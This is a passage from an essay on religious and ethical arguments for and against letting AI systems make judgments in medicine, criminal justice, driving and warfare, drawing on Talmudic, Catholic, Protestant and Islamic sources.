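The rabbis were also uneasy about convicting anyone by lot. In Joshua 7, Joshua casts lots to identify Achan as the man who stole from the spoils of Jericho. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 43b) imagines Achan protesting that if Joshua drew lots between himself and the high priest, the lot would have to fall on one of them. Joshua will need lots to divide the land, so he begs Achan not to discredit them and asks him to confess.

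Unlike drawing lots, a risk score makes a claim about the person. It ranks Luca as more dangerous than someone else, so it does part of the judge's work, whereas lots are drawn only after she has finished. This supports a distinction between automatic procedures that treat equal claims equally and those that assess people. It also suggests how to choose between the two patients who needed one ventilator. If the triage score barely predicts who will survive, drawing lots might be more honest than pretending the score gives a reason to prefer one of them.

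### Replies to the argument from outcomes

Critics' most direct reply to the first premise is that a person must answer for the judgment. On the Protestant and Islamic accounts, officials owe God a judgment they can answer for, and a hospital director who installs good software can answer only for the tool. Some doctors make a secular version of this argument. Andrew Parsons and Rodman, who helped show that AI could outdo emergency doctors, contend that AI can't accept risk or own the outcome, no matter how accurate it becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

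A critic can also cite Romans 3:8, where Paul rejects the idea that people may do evil so that good will come. If leaving a judgment to a machine is wrong in itself, preventing the 200 avoidable errors can't make it right. But this objection assumes that delegation is wrong in itself, which is the point in dispute. Outside medicine and war, the Catholic texts only urge caution about delegation, and nobody thinks that caution justifies unlimited harm. Refusing to use the machine also harms people, and a doctor who lets a patient die so that she can make the decision herself looks a little like the man in Bonhoeffer's example who won't lie to a murderer.

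Appealing to the doctor's relationship with the patient is a weaker reply. Robert Wachter, a doctor who has debated the *JAMA* authors, argues that they neglect the many things physicians contribute besides diagnosing and choosing treatment (Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). Patients surely value these things, but a doctor can comfort a patient, explain the options and notice that he is frightened while a program chooses the dose.

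Critics also worry about people who stop judging for themselves. Leo warns that ready-made answers can weaken judgment, and Aquinas holds that prudence grows only with practice. The *JAMA* paper agrees that doctors are losing skills to AI but treats this as a reason to rely on it more. The lost skill may not matter much to patients if the machine will always be available and better. But if it can fail, or if someone has to notice that its makers have changed it for the worse, a hospital needs some doctors who can still work without it.

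Leo also writes that an algorithm's error is only a flaw to correct, whereas a person's error can lead to profound change. This describes repentance well, but the person who learns from a mistake is often not the one who suffers from it. A prisoner who loses a year to a judge's bad decision, for example, gains nothing when the judge learns from it.

The most effective reply questions what "better" means. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, on aligning AI with human values, Leo writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". He fears that whoever controls these systems will build their own moral vision into them unnoticed, and he wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks involved.

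Paragraph 107 has little force against a machine that detects tumours, because everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, but much more against one that decides who should get parole. Someone must choose how many burglaries must be prevented to justify keeping one harmless man in prison, and a program can be "better" only by a standard that already includes an answer to that question. Judges bring their own values too, and they are not a cross-section of society. But there are many of them, they disagree, and a higher court can overrule them, whereas one widely used model applies the same values everywhere.

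Leo's objection, however, is about who sets the standard, not about standing, so a parliament that debated the weights in public and could change them would largely meet it. His argument also allows the machine to decide once people have agreed on the standard.

### The religious case for delegation

Some religious arguments favour letting the machine decide. Nevins notes in his responsum that drivers can be drunk, drowsy, distracted or angry, and that soldiers can be afraid. If autonomous systems came to act with greater moral consistency than people, he writes, using them might be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory". He was discussing weapons, but in a footnote he credits the argument to Yoni Brafman, then a colleague at the Jewish Theological Seminary, and says that it applies equally outside the military.

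The argument for delegating to machines that judge better has a good basis in Jewish law. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. Leviticus 19:16 forbids standing by while a neighbour's blood is shed. If self-driving cars would kill far fewer people than human drivers do, it is hard to see why a community bound by these laws would be allowed to refuse them.

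Christians could reach a similar conclusion from the doctrine of sin. The Southern Baptists say that the Fall affects how people develop and use AI. The Fall also affects judges, doctors and benefits officers, who may be tired, vain or prejudiced, so a Christian who takes the doctrine seriously should want something to check their decisions. In Islamic law, a guardian who knows of a safer way to protect an orphan's property and ignores it out of pride would be a poor trustee.

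Nevins called the use of better machines *arguably* mandatory but didn't make this a ruling, and his formal conclusions still require a person to authorise any lethal action. The two positions conflict if the machine is safer because nobody can overrule it. One could reconcile them by saying that Jews must use the safer machine for tasks such as steering and braking, where everyone wants the same result, but that a person must still decide whether to kill someone. Michael Abraham, who rejects the idea that machines are by nature worse, would presumably see no need for an exception for killing.

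The duty to save life in Jewish law supports delegation most strongly where success is easy to measure and the machine has a long successful record. It gives much less support to automating parole or child custody, where people disagree about what a good decision is. Jewish law sets aside other duties to save a life but not to save a department money, so the duty also doesn't show that officials should delegate a decision merely because a machine is cheaper or slightly more accurate.
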